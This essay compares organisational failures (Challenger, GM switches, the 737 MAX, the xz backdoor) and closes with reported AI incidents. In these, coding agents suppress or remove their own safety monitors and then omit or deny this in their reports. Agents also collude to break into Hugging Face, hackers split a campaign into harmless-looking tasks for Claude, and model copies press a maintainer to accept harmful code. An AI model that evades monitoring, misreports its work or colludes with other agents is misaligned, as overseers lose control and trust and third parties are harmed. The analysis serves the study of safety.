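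Mulloy replied that the matter was his own level's responsibility, that his team had resolved it, and that it broke no launch rule. He was right about the rule, because NASA's launch criteria set no minimum temperature for the joint. The motor had a minimum of 40°F, but Mulloy took this to mean the average temperature of the fuel, which was 55°F. A Thiokol manager at the launch site objected that such a large mass of fuel would stay warm for hours even at 100 degrees below zero. The written limit covered only the fuel, so the requirement that the seals be warm enough to work had been lost.

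A Marshall engineer had already drafted a memo in 1978 warning that leaks in the booster joint could be catastrophic, and another in 1979 calling Thiokol's defence of the design completely unacceptable. The Rogers Commission found no reply to either, and Thiokol apparently never received copies. When boosters came back with damaged O-rings, NASA and Thiokol increased the amount of damage they considered acceptable.

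### Whether the managers gambled

NASA relied partly on income from launching commercial satellites, so delays were expensive. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger disaster, wrote in an appendix to its report that NASA's management exaggerated the shuttle's reliability "to the point of fantasy". Motherboard's *The Challenger Disaster’s Minority Report* quotes his comparison with Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. Feynman also thought that officials had fooled themselves, which conflicts with the common conclusion that NASA's managers knowingly gambled with the crew's lives.

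In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (1998) concluded from NASA's records that the Challenger launch was a mistake, not misconduct. Most earlier flights had returned with undamaged boosters. When damage occurred, engineers found what looked like a local cause, fixed it and judged the remaining risk acceptable. That judgement became the standard for the next flight. Vaughan calls this process, in which both engineers and managers took part, the normalization of deviance.

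Vaughan uses "structural secrecy" to mean the way an organisation's structure keeps people from knowing what happens in its other parts, even if nobody is hiding anything. The shuttle had 60 million parts. Senior reviewers questioned each specialist group aggressively, but they could challenge only what the group presented. Dividing the work also hurt the engineers' case on the evening before the launch. They were short of time, so they split up the charts and faxed them without checking them together, and NASA's managers found errors that contradicted the engineers' argument.

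The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) put less weight on poor communication than the Rogers Commission had. The committee found that every level of shuttle management had received information about the flaws in the booster joint, and that headquarters had been briefed in detail. It agreed that the Marshall Space Flight Center should have passed on the warning about the cold, but blamed the accident mainly on years of poor technical decisions. It also complained that NASA circulated too much information and sorted it too little. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the Rogers Commission's emphasis on bad communication came to dominate, as later writers relied on the commission's evidence.

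Error better explains the years of accepted damage, but the final evening is harder to excuse. Mulloy and his manager knew that Thiokol had first advised against launching, which Aldrich would have wanted to know. Vaughan argues that they followed NASA's rules, while Aldrich testified that the rules required them to report critical problems. They may sincerely have thought the matter settled, but they knowingly withheld the information, which is concealment even if they did not intend to deceive anyone.

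The distinction affects the remedy, since punishment may deter a gambler but not someone who believes the risk is acceptable. *System Effects* describes how, after NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, investigators traced both accidents to the same features of NASA's organisation. Before the Columbia accident, NASA had grown used to foam breaking off in flight. The repetition is evidence against blaming a few reckless managers, but Vaughan worked with the Columbia investigators, so their agreement with her is not independent support.

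### A switch that turned off the airbags

In some small cars that General Motors sold from 2003, a knee or a heavy key ring could knock the ignition key out of the "run" position. The engine would then stall and the airbags would not inflate. A compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths. GM recalled the cars in 2014 and hired the lawyer Anton Valukas to find out why the recall had taken more than ten years.

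Valukas found that the engineer in charge of the ignition switch had approved it in 2002 although he knew it turned more easily than GM's specification allowed. Other engineers soon heard that cars were stalling. They classified this as an inconvenience, because a driver could still steer and brake, and rejected several repairs as too expensive. They did not realise that the airbags also switched off when the key slipped out of position. Disabling the airbags when the key is off is sensible in a parked car, and a stall is less dangerous if the airbags still work. But neither the engineers who dealt with the stalls nor those who designed the airbags were responsible for making sure that the airbags worked whenever the car was moving.

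In 2007, a police officer in Wisconsin noted that the key had been out of position in a crash that killed two teenagers, and suggested that this was why the airbags had failed. GM had his report in its files, but its engineers kept looking for another cause for years.

It took them so long partly because the switch's engineer had approved a stronger version in 2006 without giving it a new part number. Investigators saw that the airbags failed in older cars but not in newer ones, and ruled out the switch because it appeared to be the same in both. A part number works like one of Parnas's interfaces, letting people treat two parts as identical without opening them. In 2013, an engineer working for a dead driver's family opened two switches and found they were different.

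The GM case is mainly one of silent error and a dropped constraint, because most of the engineers did not know what they were overlooking. The unchanged part number hid the repair, whether or not the engineer who approved it intended that, and he later said he did not remember approving the change. Valukas found no company-wide conspiracy, but GM had commissioned his report, and his law firm had worked for GM before. The error became concealment after some GM staff understood the defect in 2012 and the company failed to tell the safety regulator, as it admitted in a 2015 settlement with US prosecutors.

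### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a faulty sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, and a program called MCAS repeatedly pushed it down. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published its investigation in September 2020.

Boeing first designed MCAS for rare manoeuvres at high speed, then extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far. In 2016, the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA staff who agreed to this set pilot training requirements and had not heard of the extension, though other FAA staff knew more about it. In 2019, an international panel of regulators found that Boeing's documents never presented MCAS as a complete system for assessment.

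Boeing also assessed the danger in separate parts. It assumed that pilots would recognise and counter a false activation within four seconds. American accident investigators found that Boeing had tested this assumption without the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off, so its test pilots faced a simpler problem than the crews who died.

The House committee also found clear cases of withheld information. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and described the result as catastrophic. The FAA lets some of a manufacturer's employees check designs on its behalf, because it lacks the staff to do all the checks itself. At least four of these employees at Boeing knew about the test, and none reported it to the FAA. Their position resembled that of the supervisors in Tirole's models, who can side with the people they are meant to watch. Boeing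 also discovered in 2017 that a warning of disagreement between the sensors did not work on most of the aircraft, but it did not tell the FAA or the airlines until after the first crash.

Boeing had a financial reason to make MCAS seem unimportant, because it had promised one airline a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the new model required pilots to train in a simulator. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury acquitted one of them the following year. Investigators and courts can disagree about whether a person meant to deceive, even when they have access to private messages.

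### A trusted maintainer

The other three cases began with an honest misjudgement, but the one discovered in March 2024 was deliberate from the start. A great deal of software depends on xz, a free program for compressing files. Its only maintainer had worked on it for years without pay. From 2021, a contributor calling himself Jia Tan sent in useful work, while other accounts, possibly fake, complained that the maintainer was too slow. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and in early 2024 released two versions containing hidden code that would have let whoever held a secret key take control of many servers.

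The server login program that the code attacked didn't use xz directly, but some versions of Linux linked the two through a third component. The login program's developers therefore had little reason to examine xz, and most people who did use it trusted its maintainers. An attack after years of good work resembles the adverse selection that Rauba and colleagues describe in AI models.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the malicious code while testing a database, when he noticed that logins were taking about half a second longer than they should and traced the delay to xz. He warned other developers before the affected versions had reached most servers. Because xz's code and history were public, he could investigate without anyone's permission, although nobody else had used that access to find the problem sooner. Nobody had assigned him to check xz, and a delegate who ignored everything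 outside a narrow brief would have missed the problem.

Unlike the other cases, this attack has had no official inquiry, and Jia Tan's identity is still unknown. The public emails and code show how the attack happened, but not who planned it or whether they tried the same thing elsewhere.

### Are such accidents inevitable?

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have accidents however well people run them. These systems are complex, meaning their parts can interact in ways nobody foresaw. They are also tightly coupled, so a failure spreads before anyone can understand it. Adding backups may make matters worse, because each backup creates new interactions and encourages people to take more risks.

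Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others replied by studying organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents, such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers. They found that staff in these high-reliability organisations constantly look for signs of failure, distrust simple explanations, and defer to whoever knows most about the problem, regardless of rank. Workers may break a foolish rule to keep the system safe. At Thiokol, by contrast, managers overruled the engineers who knew most about the joint.

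*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) criticises both theories named in its title. Perrow, who proposed the first, classed nuclear weapons and aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, yet no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident and airliners rarely crashed. He put manufacturing and mining in safer categories, although both have had many accidents. Perrow himself acknowledged that he might have judged an industry's complexity partly by how often it had accidents, which would make the argument circular.

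Leveson and colleagues argue that the other side's examples are not tightly coupled. Air traffic control is safe because its designers divided the sky into sectors, limited the handoffs between them, and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake. Leveson and colleagues conclude that risk depends on the particular design, and that engineers can often remove a hazard instead of adding a backup. Looser coupling usually reduces efficiency somewhat, as it does when aircraft fly further apart.

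Perrow's theory fits the four cases only in part, and he did not count Challenger as the kind of accident it describes. Engineers had warned about the O-rings, and a test pilot had shown that MCAS could be deadly. The GM switch fits most closely, because its effect on the airbags surprised both groups of engineers. But GM had more than ten years to discover the connection, so the first warning and the last death were not tightly coupled. In each case, someone knew the decisive fact early enough to act on it or tell someone who could. That supports the high-reliability researchers' advice, though it doesn't show how many accidents the advice would prevent.

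### AI agents that turned off their monitors

On 20 October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which its coding agents had weakened the system that monitors them for misbehaviour. Both agents were doing ordinary engineering work, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026).

In the first case, a researcher told an agent not to post messages in a workplace chat. The agent and its sub-agent agreed at first that the instruction did not cover automatic safety alerts, and the sub-agent warned against silencing them. The agent then changed its mind and ordered the sub-agent to suppress the alerts, which it did. The monitor kept recording, but nobody received its warnings. The agent told the researcher only that it had sent no messages.

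In the second case, another agent had told the lead agent never to disable the monitor. When the lead agent delegated the job to a sub-agent, it weakened this to monitoring "as appropriate" to some existing code, and both agents took the new wording as permission to remove the monitor. The lead agent left the removal out of its report and denied it when the user asked directly. As with the GM engineers, the false statement came after a constraint had been lost.

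CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* reports that OpenAI found several further cases of agents launching software without monitoring. The company does not know whether its models were following instructions too eagerly or tend to avoid being watched. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* quotes the company as saying that the agents in both main cases had considered whether to preserve the safeguards. This rules out forgetting but does not establish a motive. OpenAI plans to restart agents from the same point many times to see how often they make the same choice. Investigators could not repeat the decisions of Thiokol's managers in this way.

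OpenAI has added an automatic reviewer that looks for attempts to disable monitoring and blocks them, without waiting for an explanation of why they happen. The company also plans to shut down any work that lacks an approved monitoring plan. These measures do not depend on the agents having good intentions, but the reviewer can only block attempts it recognises.

### When the group behaves worse than its members

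*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) reviews three other incidents for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on how AI systems work together. Anderson concludes that agents that are safe individually are often not safe as a group.

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which human hackers used Claude to split the work into tasks that looked harmless and had sub-agents carry them out. A sub-agent that knew less about the whole campaign had less reason to refuse its task. Hyland and colleagues recommend limiting what agents know for safety, but here it helped the attackers.

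In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately during a test collaborated and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing so. OpenAI believes that training agents to serve as sub-agents was an important cause of their deference to each other. Training that makes a delegate useful to an orchestrator may also make it too ready to follow a group.

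The third incident resembles the pressure on xz's maintainer. During a security test by the UK AI Security Institute, copies of Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to persuade the maintainer of a public software project to accept harmful code. They also used accounts that other copies had created.

Anderson cautions that the OpenAI agents that found each other were probably already looking for ways to cheat, so the group may have encouraged their misconduct more than caused it. OpenAI had also switched off its usual monitoring for those tests and used models that refused fewer hacking requests. The incident is therefore weak evidence about how agents behave under normal safeguards.

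People at OpenAI also missed warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that the company failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. In its own account, OpenAI calls for safeguards that work as fast as the agents do, but speed would not have been enough in this case, since the company had weeks to respond to the alert.

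### Starting from failures

Investigators choose these cases because something went wrong, which makes it hard to tell a cause from a common habit. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 projects fail, and investigators find that managers withheld a warning in 8 of the 10. If managers also withheld a warning in 99 of the 990 successful projects, then 7 per cent of the projects where they withheld one failed, compared with 0.2 per cent of the others. But if they withheld a warning in 792 of the successful projects, the failure rate was 1 per cent whether or not they withheld one. Reports on the ten failures would be the same in both situations.

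Thiokol's engineers had this problem on the night before the launch. They argued that cold made the O-rings leak, but someone pointed out that gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F (24°C). Temperature seems to matter little if one looks only at flights with damage. The Rogers Commission later added the flights without damage and found that all four flights at 63°F (17°C) or below had damaged O-rings, compared with three of the twenty warmer ones. The engineers had those figures but had not put them on one chart.

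Investigators also know the outcome, so the worry about the O-rings now stands out among all those people raised about the shuttle's 60 million parts. Vaughan found that all but one of the contractor's engineers left the telephone conference expecting more damage to the boosters but no catastrophe. Witnesses know the outcome too, and some have reputations to protect. Of two Marshall managers on the same first call with Thiokol, one testified that the company had recommended a delay, and the other that it had only raised questions. Either they understood the call differently at the time, or one of them remembered it differently after the accident.

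Published AI incidents do not provide rates either, partly because companies decide which ones to publish. OpenAI treated the Hugging Face breach as a security incident and disclosed it the next day. According to SiliconANGLE, the company had regarded its agents' activity on a wiki as more of the misbehaviour it had already described in its research. A rise in published cases could therefore mean that agents are behaving worse, that companies are watching them more closely, or that companies have changed their disclosure rules. To find out how often agents drop a monitoring requirement when they hand over a task, OpenAI would also have to count the handoffs in which they kept it.
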